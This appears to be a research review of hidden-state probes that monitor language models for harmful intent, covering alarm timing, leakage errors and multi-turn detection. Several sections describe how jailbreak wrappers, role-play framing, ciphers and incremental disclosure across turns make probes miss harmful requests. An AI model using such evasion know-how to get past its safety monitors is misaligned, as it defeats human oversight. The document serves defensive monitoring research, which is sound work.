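Neighboring tokens share most of their context, so real hidden states are not independent, and false alarms tend to cluster in the same prompts. With a 1% rate at each position, the rate per prompt could be as low as 1%, if all the alarms fell in the same prompts, or as high as 50%, if they never overlapped. A safer method is to take the highest score in each benign prompt and set the threshold so that only 1% of these maximums exceed it. Doda found that a probe that could fire at any position gave scores too noisy to use directly.

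Reading fewer positions also reduces false alarms. *PGuard* can be set to report a score only once every several tokens. With one reading every ten tokens, the 50-token prompt would have five chances of a false alarm, and the calculation that assumes independent readings would give a 4.9% chance of at least one. However, an alarm could then come up to nine tokens late.

A stricter criterion, a sustained crossing, requires the score to stay above the threshold for several tokens. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.5% in the calculation that assumes independent scores, but the benefit would be smaller with real scores, which are correlated. A sustained-crossing rule would also miss brief signals. Doda describes disguised harmful prompts whose scores rise early and then collapse by the final token. A rule that requires the score to stay high until the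 end would record no onset for these prompts.

Prompts that never cross the threshold have no onset. Leaving them out can make a detector look faster than it is, because the cases it catches are often the most obvious ones. Among the unsafe replies that *PGuard* detects, for instance, it flags 86.3% within the first 10% of the reply. That percentage excludes the unsafe replies it missed.

### How extraction changes the direction

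Researchers also have to decide how to turn the hidden states of a prefix into one vector for the probe. They can use the latest token's state alone, average the states of all tokens so far, or use max-pooling, which takes the largest value each dimension reaches across those tokens.

Llorente-Saguer compared harm directions found by max-pooling over the words of a prompt with directions from the last template token, using the same layer of four chat models. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, but each still worked on vectors extracted by the other method, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99. So different extraction methods can recover different harm directions even when the resulting probes all perform well.

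Part of that angle may come from reading at different positions. The refusal plan is easiest to read at the last template token, while max-pooling draws on the user's own words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

Max-pooling also keeps the largest value so far in each dimension, which can only stay the same or increase, so the pooled vector carries information about how many tokens the model has read. It can preserve the effect of an alarming word even after the context has shown it to be harmless, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Averaging has the opposite problem, because one revealing word at the end of a long prompt barely changes the mean.

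A detector can also keep its own memory of earlier tokens. One version of *PGuard* maintains running averages of the form

mₜ = αhₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

where a small α makes the average change slowly. Built on the model Qwen3.5-9B, this version had a mean F1 of 0.836 on harmful prompts, against 0.822 for a version that used only the current token. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The difference is small, but it complicates the meaning of "readable at token t". A detector with memory may still flag evidence that a probe can no longer find in the current hidden state.

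### What the words alone disclose

Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.9 halfway through a set of prompts. The model may have inferred something subtle, or the first half of each prompt may already contain words such as "bomb" and "steal". Researchers can't tell which from the probe's score alone, so they also need a text baseline, a classifier that receives only the words of the same prefix.

If the probe beats the baseline, the model has probably combined the words, or connected them with knowledge from its training, in a way the baseline cannot. If the two perform equally well, the words alone may be enough to reveal harmful intent. The gap between the two curves at each token is therefore more informative than the probe's curve alone.

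A gap between probe and baseline is more informative when the baseline is strong. Word counts don't show who threatens whom, so a classifier based on them is fairly easy to beat. Mishra and colleagues used one such classifier and two stronger ones based on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network produces to summarize a text. They trained all three on the same examples as their probes, and the stronger two did about as well as the probes on complete prompts. A prefix study would have to retrain these baselines at every length, because a classifier trained only on complete prompts might fail on fragments for the same reasons as a fixed probe.

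The nurse pair also provides a check that requires no training. Any probe and the text baseline must each give both versions identical scores during the 14 words they share. In a test set made entirely of such pairs, the AUROC over the shared words is therefore exactly 0.5, counting ties as half.

Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 over the words they share with their benign twins. The twins then have the same three scores. Of the nine possible comparisons, the harmful prompt scores higher in three, scores lower in three and ties in three. Counting each tie as half gives 4.5 out of 9, or 0.5. A clear departure from 0.5 over the shared words means there is an error in the experiment. For example, the twins may have received different templates, or only one of them may have ended up in the test set.

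### An audit of truncation and leakage

Errors of this kind have changed published results. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrected two earlier versions of the same study. Its probes had to identify which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred, not detect harm, but the mistakes would be just as easy to make with prefixes.

One mistake in the second version of the study was to cut long inputs to 384 tokens by removing the end. The two texts in each pair shared a conversation and differed only in the final reply, so truncation made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical. Another 34 had been identical from the start. The probe gave both texts in each of these pairs the same score, and the evaluation counted every tie as an error.

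Counting ties as errors lowered the reported accuracy to 56.5%. Counting each tie as half correct, as in the AUROC calculation above, raised it to 60.6%. Prefix studies include identical inputs by design, so there can be very many ties at early positions. Treating them as errors would push the start of the curve below chance and make the later rise look steeper.

The other mistake was leakage between the training and test data. The first version turned each pair into two examples, one the exact negative of the other, then split them into training and test sets without keeping pairs together. A probe that had learned one example automatically got the other right. The probe scored 84.5%, while the corrected value is 61.5%.

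Leakage can also lower a score. Another probe in the first version judged replies one at a time, and 74% of the test replies had a partner in the training data from the same conversation but with the opposite label. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, so it was right only 21.75% of the time, far below chance. Kirin originally interpreted this as evidence about how the model represents preference. When both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the train-test split, the probe was right 54.9% of the time.

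Prefix studies are especially prone to leakage, because one prompt can supply dozens of nearly identical examples. All of a prompt's prefixes, its matched twin and any rewordings have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Mishra and colleagues kept groups of related texts together in this way when they split their complete prompts.

### Alarm timing against human marks

Few studies compare a detector's alarms with a human judgment of where harm begins. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies. Its detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the features that are more active in unsafe text than in safe text. The method selects these features using labels for whole samples, so the detector is not trained on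 token-level labels.

To test its timing, they took 300 replies in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Human annotators marked the tokens with explicitly risky content, and the first marked token counted as the true onset. They then recorded where each of three detectors first raised an alarm, as a fraction of the reply's length.

NExT-Guard's alarms were distributed similarly to the human marks. The other two detectors, SCM and a streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, raised many more alarms near the beginning, before the marked content. Fang and colleagues interpret these as premature alarms triggered by keywords. *From Judgment to Interference* reports that SCM detects over 80% of harmful replies within the first 30% of their tokens, but some of those detections may also have come before any harmful content appeared.

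The two distributions can match even if the alarm comes too early in one reply and too late in another, so measuring the difference between alarm and mark within each reply would be a better test. Selecting replies with easily located passages also leaves out the cases in which timing is hardest to judge.

These results concern replies and don't transfer directly to prompts. When a model starts to reply, it has already processed the whole request, and a streaming detector can use that request too. Four of the five classifiers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 with none of the reply as input, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 with all of it. An alarm at the first word of a reply may therefore be a late detection of a harmful prompt. The same could be true of the early alarms in *PGuard*, and there were no human annotations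 to compare them with.

### Readings at one third and two thirds of a prompt

To measure this directly, researchers would cut ordinary text prompts at fixed fractions of their length, train a probe for each fraction, and compare it with a text baseline. None of the studies found for this report did this. The closest result is in *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which studied prompts that combine an image with text.

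One study used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that processes both text and images. Its detector compared hidden states from three positions in the text and an average over all tokens. The three positions were read from the full prompt, which is equivalent to cutting the prompt at each position and reading the last token.

| Hidden state used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text token at one third | 0.829 |
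| Text token at two thirds | 0.851 |
| Last text token | 0.920 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.875 |

The detector is well above chance after one third of the text, and most of the later improvement comes in the final third. This fits the idea that in many prompts the revealing words come near the end. But the model processes the image before any of the text, so even the first measurement can draw on the whole image. In a separate test, the same method with a text-only model scored 0.797 on the complete text. That is lower than the score from the image and one third of the text, although the two models differ. Much of the early signal may therefore come from the image.

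The detector may also be partly recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, because all the benign prompts came from one dataset, while the malicious ones came from that dataset and a second one. The researchers checked this at the last token by using only prompts from the first dataset, and the AUROC remained at 0.911. They didn't repeat the check at earlier positions, where differences in the opening wording of the two datasets' prompts could matter more.

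The detector was trained on 1,281 unlabeled prompts, only six of which were malicious. It first flagged the prompts likely to be malicious, and in the standard setup it flagged 20, five of them correctly. A classifier trained on such noisy labels could miss a harm signal that a probe trained on correct labels would find one third of the way through the prompt.

The increase of 0.022 between one third and two thirds of the way through the prompt is too small to interpret. With the same model and data, reading a different point inside each layer changed the AUROC by 0.021, and the result at the last token varied by about 0.019 across five runs. The study reports no text baseline at any of the three positions and doesn't mark where each prompt discloses its intent, so it can't show whether the AUROC rose to 0.920 because the model inferred the intent or because more revealing words had appeared.

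## What can be read before the last token of a single prompt

People who want a harmful answer often surround the request with other text, such as a story or a role for the model to play, so the request may come well before the position that most probes read. Doda tested whether probes reading the end of the prompt miss such requests, and whether the same probes would have detected them at earlier positions.

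### Misses at the last token

The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, which Han, Qian and colleagues built to make a model refuse when a probe predicts a harmful reply (*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, 2025). Doda used their released probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. All three were trained only on the last token of plain prompts.

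Doda then put harmful SORRY-Bench requests inside wrappers, which are misleading texts taken from HarmBench. This gave 900 wrapped prompts for each model.

| Model | Plain requests flagged | Wrapped requests flagged | Wrapped requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 250 of 900 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 118 of 900 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 328 of 900 |

The underlying requests are the same in both conditions, so the wrappers must cause the drop. A lower threshold would catch more of these requests, but it would also increase the probes' already many false alarms on XSTest.

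Han and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in their probe, whose errors included unsafe queries hidden among safe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports it for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. A linear probe on the prompt still detected most harmful requests after automatic rewording, but it missed more when they were nested in benign-looking text.

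### Why a wider probe did not help

SafeSwitch probes have a narrow middle layer. In Doda's versions, this layer reduces the 4,096 numbers of a hidden state to 64, and the probe computes its score from those. If the reduction discards the evidence of harm, a probe with a wider layer should detect more wrapped requests.

| Width of the middle layer | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
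| 128 | 74.3% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| 256 | 75.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| 512 | 76.3% | 91.9% | 56.2% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 87.6% | 55.7% |

As the probe got wider, detection rose slightly for Llama, went up and down for Mistral and fell for OLMo3. One likely reason is that the training data contain no wrapped prompts, so the probe isn't trained to use the extra width for them. A simpler reason may be that the probe is linear, as Doda describes it. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single set of weights, whatever the width between them. Extra width can help only if there is a nonlinear step between the layers, as there normally is in the type of network that Han and colleagues describe.

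Doda also measured which differences between prompts the probe can respond to. The first layer reads only a 64-dimensional subspace of the hidden state and ignores everything outside it. For a direction d, the share that falls inside the subspace is

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Π is the projection onto the subspace. The direction from the average benign training prompt to the average harmful one had a share of 9.0% to 12.6%, depending on the model. The direction from the average benign training prompt to the average missed prompt had only 2.4% to 3.5%. Doda concludes that the probe is poorly placed to detect what sets the missed prompts apart.

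Doda doesn't give a baseline for these percentages, but a random direction would have an average share of 64/4,096, or about 1.6%. The share for the direction to the missed prompts is therefore 1.5 to 2.2 times chance, while the share for the harm direction from training is about six to eight times chance.

A bigger problem is that the direction to the missed prompts comes from comparing wrapped harmful prompts with plain benign ones, so it includes the length, the role-play and everything else the wrapper adds. A good harm probe should ignore most of that, so the small share can't show that the probe overlooks evidence of harm.

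Doda also compared the wrapped prompts that the probe caught with those it missed. Inside the probe's subspace, the difference between the two groups points in much the same direction as the harm direction from training, with cosines of 0.68 to 0.78, compared with only 0.32 to 0.39 in the full space. Doda suggests that the probe catches a wrapped request when its last hidden state still resembles that of a plain harmful prompt. That may be right, but the probe's own score determined which prompts counted as caught, and this selection alone would produce some agreement inside its subspace.

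### The score at the request

Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the prompt. Doda searched for the exact token sequence of the harmful request inside its wrapper and found it in 279 of the 696 missed prompts across the three models.

| Model | Missed prompts | Request located | Highest score within the request | Score at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 87 (35%) | 0.998 | 0.174 |
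| Mistral-7B | 118 | 65 (55%) | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 127 (39%) | 0.946 | 0.121 |

In all 279 prompts, the probe's score rose above the 0.5 threshold somewhere in the request but was below it at the last token. In samples of 50 plain harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 50 from AdvBench, the score was also high within the request, but the probe still flagged 90% to 100% of the prompts at the last token. Doda infers that the probe can read evidence of harm at the request, but that the wrapper makes this evidence unavailable to it by the last token.

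The other 417 missed prompts provide no evidence either way. They may be harder cases, because an exact search fails whenever a wrapper changes the wording of the request. "All located requests" therefore refers to 40% of the misses, which are probably not a random sample.

Even for the located requests, the result is weaker than it looks. In the appendix, a request's score is that of its highest-scoring token, so a 15-token request has 15 chances to pass the threshold. To interpret a 100% success rate, we need to know how often benign text of the same length would also pass.

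Doda doesn't report that rate, but another result suggests it could be high. When Doda used the highest score anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling over positions), the probes flagged all of the wrapped harmful prompts and all of the benign XSTest prompts. For Llama, the highest score in a safe XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as within the harmful requests, while the score at the last token averaged 0.229. So the pattern of a high score followed by a low one, which Doda treats as typical of missed harmful prompts, also occurs in safe questions.

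This doesn't quite refute Doda's inference. Doda doesn't say where the highest scores in the safe prompts occur, and they might come from formatting tokens or from one unusual position. If so, a high score within the request would be stronger evidence of harmful intent.

A better test would put a harmful request and a harmless one in the same place in the same wrapper. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) has such prompts, with four wrappers and a benign counterpart for each request with the same topic and format. Nobody has independently validated the counterparts, and one of them was still harmful. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) also varies harmful intent and wrapping separately. If Doda's probes fired on all the harmful requests in such a set but only a fifth of the benign ones, the case for an early harm signal would be much stronger.

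### Probes trained to read every position

Another reason to distrust the high scores is that Doda's probes were trained only on last tokens. Hidden states in the middle of a sentence differ from those at the end in many ways unrelated to harm, and the probes were never trained to ignore those differences.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the hidden states at all positions of a prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on short, benign security questions that resemble attacks and on coding prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. Two of the probes compute several scores for each token, take the highest value of each score across all tokens, and add these values together. Another averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

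| How the probe combines positions | Short benign lookalikes flagged | Very long benign prompts flagged | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 11% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Highest scores, trained with weighted averages | 17% | 44% | 0% |
| Highest scores, also used in training | 6% | 82% | 0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 7% | 1.2% | 3% |

Averaging dilutes a short request, while taking the highest scores gives a benign prompt with 900,000 tokens as many chances of a false alarm.

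On short prompts, though, the two highest-score probes flagged 6% and 17% of the benign lookalikes, compared with 100% in Doda's test. XSTest prompts are short questions, so the number of positions can't fully explain Doda's result. A more likely cause is that Doda applied a probe trained only on the last token to other positions. The comparison is rough, because the topics and models differ and because Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds to make false alarms rare on ordinary traffic.

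### Whether the evidence is gone by the end

As with a probe that fails early in a prompt, a low score at the last token doesn't prove that the evidence is missing there. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested a way to make the end of the prompt easier to read. They followed the user's message with a short instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input. The probe read the last token of this instruction, and the software then discarded the instruction so that it wouldn't affect the real reply.

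Each probe was tested on datasets it was not trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. Across nine datasets, the average gain was 0.038 when the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign", and 0.036 when it named them "A" and "B". An instruction to read the message carefully also helped on HarmBench, so some of the gain there may come from moving the read position.

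So a probe can fail at the usual last token even though the model can still use the request a few tokens later. But the added tokens can attend directly to the request, so we can't infer from their hidden states whether the original last token contained evidence of harmful intent.

### The trajectory model

As an alternative to taking the highest score, Doda judges the whole sequence of hidden states in the user's text and calls this sequence a trajectory. Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the 64 directions along which the hidden states of the training prompts vary most. Each token then becomes a point with 64 coordinates, and a prompt becomes a path through these points.

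Doda fitted two hidden Markov models to such paths, one to harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as switching between a few unobserved conditions, each of which tends to produce points in a different region. Doda's models have two conditions each. Training estimates the two regions and how likely the sequence is to switch between them. (The conditions are a statistical device and have nothing to do with the language model's hidden states.)

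For a prompt with T tokens and path z, the score is

s(z) = [log p(z | harmful model) − log p(z | benign model)] / T

Suppose a 20-token prompt has a log-likelihood of −1,900 under the harmful model and −1,920 under the benign one. The difference is 20, and dividing by the length gives a score of 1. Without that division, long prompts would tend to get more extreme scores because the differences at each token add up. Doda chose the threshold that best separated harmful from benign prompts in the plain training set, without using any wrapped prompts or XSTest questions.

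| Model | Wrapped prompts flagged | Last-token misses recovered | XSTest false alarms, last-token probe | XSTest false alarms, trajectory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model catches more wrapped prompts than the last-token probe and raises fewer false alarms. However, all the wrapped prompts in the test are harmful, and the benign prompts are short questions without wrappers, so the model could do well just by detecting the wrapper.

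It could do this even if its training data contained no wrappers. Suppose the benign model is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful model is a bell curve with the same center and a standard deviation of 1.5. A point four units from the center is about 57 times as likely under the wider curve. If the harmful training prompts were more varied, unusual text of any kind would tend to look harmful. Doda doesn't report which of the two models is wider.

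Detecting disguised requests by their framing can work well in practice. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to split a hidden state into one vector for a prompt's goal and another for its framing. Each pair of training prompts shares either a goal or a framing, but not both. Their detector flags prompts with unusual framing vectors, and they report that it catches disguised requests better than existing methods in several model families. The split is deliberately incomplete, so the framing vector may still carry some information about the goal.

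The obvious check is to run the trajectory model on harmless role-play. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports a similar test on models that process images and text. On 218 benign role-play prompts, four detectors had false-alarm rates from 7% to 34%, so a detector that is good at catching disguised requests may still flag harmless fiction.

Length is another possible shortcut. Dividing by T stops the score from growing automatically with the number of tokens, but a typical token in a long prompt may still differ from one in a short prompt. Doda checked whether longer prompts tend to score higher. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.48 for XSTest, and 0.29, −0.03 and 0.25 for the wrapped prompts on Llama, Mistral and OLMo3. Doda describes these correlations as weak to moderate. But each one compares prompts within a single set, and the main difference in length is probably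 between the two sets, because a wrapped prompt contains a template as well as a request. Doda lists length-controlled prompts as future work.

Doda also points out that the 64 PCA directions contain more of the difference between missed and benign prompts (11.5% for Llama, 29.2% for Mistral and 33.7% for OLMo3) than the probe's subspace does. But PCA selects the directions of greatest variation, so it tends to include large differences in style as well as any evidence of harm.

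It is also unclear whether token order matters, because Doda doesn't compare the model with a probe trained on the average of all the user's tokens, which would ignore order. The score can be computed for any prefix, but the results cover only complete prompts. They suggest that tokens before the last one contain useful information, but they don't show how early a detector could use it.

### Requiring several tokens to agree

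A different approach is to keep a score for each token but train the probe so that isolated high scores matter less. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) does this to reduce false alarms on benign conversations that contain technical terms from biology or chemistry.

The probe gives each token t a score zₜ and averages it with the scores of the previous 15 tokens:

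z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

During training, the score for a whole text is the mean of its eight highest window averages. A harmful text therefore needs eight high windows to score high, and a benign text scores low only if even its eight highest windows are low. He and colleagues also penalize widely varying window scores in benign texts, which discourages sudden spikes. They don't apply this penalty to harmful texts, where the evidence may be concentrated in a few places.

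Neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight windows are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Suppose one token in the middle of a text scores 40 and all the others score −1. Every window containing that token averages (40 − 15)/16, or about 1.6, and there are 16 such windows. A single token can therefore supply all eight windows. Training makes such extreme scores less likely, but the rule doesn't prevent them. In use, the detector smooths the window scores with a running average that gives the newest one a weight of 0.1, instead of counting windows.

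At a 1% false-alarm rate, He and colleagues report a 35.55% gain (probably in percentage points) over earlier streaming probes in the share of harmful cases caught. AUROC improved only slightly. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.974 for SWiM, the probe they built on, to 0.982.

They also tested directly for keyword errors. They put 64 terms associated with biological harm in harmless contexts such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. One language model wrote the prompts, another rated how suspicious they were, and the researchers kept the 448 rated clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on this test than on the main ones, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The new probe's AUROC was 1.5 percentage points higher than SWiM's on Llama and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3.

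Individual examples help explain why the improvement is limited. When a novelist asked for names of fictional diseases and mentioned "Neo-Ebola", SWiM flagged the request and the new probe didn't. But most of the probes flagged players who asked for advice on a video game about spreading a disease. Requiring high scores across many tokens doesn't help much in that case, because the whole conversation is about infection and many tokens score high. He et al. report similar trouble with long professional discussions full of technical terms.

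Another experiment suggests that the probe's score depends on what the model can decode from the text, not on the literal spelling of these words. When the researchers encoded the user's text with five simple ciphers, the AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.64. After they fine-tuned Llama to understand each cipher, the same probe reached 0.97 to 0.99 without retraining. The probe could still be responding to dangerous terms after the model has decoded them.

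Most of this evidence comes from whole exchanges. The 35.55% gain came from the biology data, where each exchange includes the user's messages and the model's replies under one label. Exchanges in the biology and chemistry data average about 3,000 tokens. Only the chemistry training data and the keyword test clearly consist of users' prompts alone. The gain over SWiM was much smaller on the chemistry tests, at 1.7 to 2.8 points on a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-alarm rates. He and colleagues give no detection rate for harmful prompts without replies, and they don't report when alarms occur in harmful exchanges, so some alarms may come only after the model has begun to answer.

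## Harmful intent revealed over several turns

A user can also spread a request over several messages. In incremental disclosure, each message is innocuous alone and the purpose shows only in the sequence. Suppose someone sends a chat assistant three messages about the nurse:

1. "I'm furious with the nurse who treated my father."
2. "What time do evening shifts at the hospital usually end?"
3. "Which exit would she use to get to her car?"

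The first two messages could be innocent, since relatives get angry with nurses and visitors ask about shifts. The third message alone could come from someone giving a friend a lift. Together, the three messages suggest that the user means to wait for the nurse after dark. The disclosure point is probably the word "car", though even then the user may only want to complain in person.

Suppose a second user begins with "I'm so grateful to the nurse who treated my father", sends the same second and third messages, and plans to bring flowers. If the hidden states for the two users differ at "car", the difference must come through attention from the first turn (or from the assistant's replies to it). But a probe could separate the two users at "furious" and "grateful", before either has asked for anything, just by telling anger from gratitude. So a high AUROC in the first turn of a conversation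 may not mean that the probe has detected harm.

### Which turn to mark

A disclosure point is harder to mark in a conversation than in a single prompt. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), human raters who knew the attacker's objective from the outset judged 2,177 dialogues turn by turn. Such a rater may see bad intent in the question about shifts when other readers would see none. Marks made with this knowledge are probably too early, so a probe compared with them would look slower than it is.

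*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) treats every turn of a harmful conversation as evidence of harmful intent, since no turn is harmful by itself. One of its tests uses 600 harmful conversations, averaging five user turns, each paired with a benign conversation on the same topic to make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing the topic. Because the first turn is labeled the same way as the rest, a detector is still rewarded for guessing at that point how the conversation will end.

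Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, instead mark the first turn at which the model's reply would complete the information a capable person needs to do the harm. This turn depends on the model's replies as well as the user's messages, so two conversations with identical user messages can reach it at different times, or one may never reach it.

The assistant's help can also come before or after the disclosure point. If the assistant answers the question about the exit with "I don't know", the user has made their purpose plain but hasn't received help. If a user first obtains the nurse's address and only then mentions revenge, a probe that fires at the disclosure point detects the intent as early as any probe could, but too late for the assistant to withhold the address.

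### Four views of the same conversation

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez tracked harmfulness across whole conversations. They used three models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it) and three families of automatically generated conversations (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming). Each conversation had at most ten turns.

They read the model's internal states at two positions in each turn. They computed a harm direction at the instruction token, using harmful and benign conversations. They computed a success-or-failure direction at the formatting token that closes the user's turn, which comes before the last template token, using conversations that ended in a harmful answer and conversations that didn't.

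The directions came from JailbreakBench, whose 100 harmful and 100 benign goals form pairs on the same topics. Husieva and Alvarez subtracted within pairs so that the topic would cancel out. (If every pair counts equally, this gives the same direction as an ordinary difference of means. The topic cancels because both sides cover the same topics.)

Their test set, 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from WildJailbreak, is less well controlled. They chose goals unlike the training goals, which makes the test harder, but the harmful and benign goals differ in topic. The harmful goals include ivory smuggling and falsified financial records, while the benign ones include entry fees for the Grand Canyon and how to roast a turkey. A direction that responds partly to talk of crime could therefore do well on this test.

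To find out what the earlier turns contribute, Husieva and Alvarez gave the models four versions of the conversation.

| What the model receives | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| The full history | The reference for the other three |
| The current turn alone | Whether earlier turns add anything |
| Neutral filler, then the current turn | Whether the content of earlier turns matters, or only the presence of earlier text |
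| The whole conversation in one message | Whether the division into turns matters |

In the nurse example, the furious and the grateful user send the same third message. If the model receives only that message, or receives it after the same filler, its input is identical for both users and no probe can separate them. A probe might separate them if the model receives the full history. If a probe did equally well with and without the history on another set of conversations, the last messages in that set would already reveal the harmful intent.

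The comparison can also help explain why a direction found on single prompts may fail in a conversation. Earlier turns may shift the hidden states of the current message, or the messages may be worded less directly than the prompts used to find the direction. If wording is the main cause, removing the history should make little difference. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that harm representations shift over a conversation and often don't align with those from single prompts.

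### How much earlier turns help

Tests of two detectors on other conversations led to opposite conclusions about whether including earlier turns helps. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) scored each user turn either alone or together with all earlier user turns, and flagged a conversation if any turn's score crossed a fixed threshold. Including the earlier turns raised accuracy from 77.2% to 89.3%. Most of the gain came from benign conversations, where the false alarm rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0%. The share of harmful conversations that the detector missed fell only from 6.3% to 4.2%.

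Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found that conversation history made detection worse on Llama-3.1-8B. Their detector pairs the user's text with an agreeable opening such as "Sure", computes the gradient (how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely), and compares it with the typical gradient for unsafe prompts. It doesn't read hidden states. They tested it on 537 human-written jailbreak conversations and 2,000 real benign conversations of similar length, using only the user's turns.

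| Model and harmful conversations | AUROC, highest single turn | AUROC, all user turns together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, written by people | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written by people | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, successful Crescendo | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on Llama to dilution, in which benign turns pull the gradient away from the unsafe direction. That doesn't explain why the full history did slightly better on Qwen.

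An AUROC of 0.81 from single turns also suggests that many of the conversations written by people contain at least one message that looks unsafe alone, so they aren't pure cases of incremental disclosure. The successful Crescendo conversations are closer to pure cases, and the detector did no better than chance on their single turns. It did worse than chance on all the user turns together, usually ranking the harmful conversations below ordinary ones. The detector wasn't given the assistant's replies, where much of the harmful content appeared.

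The results depended as much on the benign conversations as on the harmful ones. With windows of three user turns, the AUROC was 0.98 against synthetic benign chats and 0.76 against real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The synthetic chats were also shorter, so realism isn't the only difference between the two sets. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any study of conversations whose benign examples are tidier than real chats.

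### From early turns to late ones

In Husieva and Alvarez's experiments, the harm signal was weak in early turns and grew stronger later, mainly in the middle and late layers. AUROC generally rose from early to late stages, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that a model may encode a conversation as harmful well before the turn in which it gives the harmful answer.

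A simple explanation for the rise is that later messages contain more evidence of intent. In ActorAttack conversations, the harmful content appears only late, so a probe may do poorly at the start because there is nothing to detect yet. To show that the model infers the harmful purpose before the text reveals it, an experiment would need to retrain a text baseline at each turn and mark the point where the user discloses the purpose. It would also need to check whether topic explains any rise before that point, since people with harmful goals tend to raise different subjects from people with harmless ones.

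Husieva and Alvarez derived their harm directions from final-turn states, which also favors late turns. A low score on an early turn is therefore as ambiguous as a fixed probe's low score near the start of a prompt. Fitting a separate direction for each turn would help resolve this.

The reported AUROC is the median across layers, which can hide layers that detect harmful intent well at an early turn. Suppose that at the second turn ten of a model's 32 layers reach 0.90 and the other 22 reach 0.60. The median is 0.60, although a monitor that read one of the ten better layers would do much better. Reporting the best layer on the test set would overstate performance, because some layer always looks good by luck, so the fair method is to choose the layer on separate data.

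The directions also transferred unevenly between families of conversations. A direction generally worked best on the family it came from. Transfer was weakest when X-Teaming was involved, and the directions from Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most alike. Cosine similarities between the families' directions were low to moderate even where the AUROCs were comparable. Husieva and Alvarez interpret this as several related harm directions within a shared space. Some of the difference could also come from style, if each direction picks up phrasing specific to its own family. In either case, a probe fitted to one family could detect harmful intent in another late or not at all, so the onset it measures would partly depend on which conversations it was trained on.

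### Successful and failed conversations

Husieva and Alvarez found that the harm direction and the success-or-failure direction are only weakly aligned. They take this as evidence that the model keeps harm and refusal separate throughout a conversation, as Zhao and colleagues found it does in single prompts, and that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

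The weak alignment is partly expected, given how the two directions were built. The harm direction comes from comparing harmful conversations with benign ones. The success-or-failure direction comes from comparing two groups of harmful conversations, so whatever harm the groups have in common cancels out. The two directions also come from different tokens.

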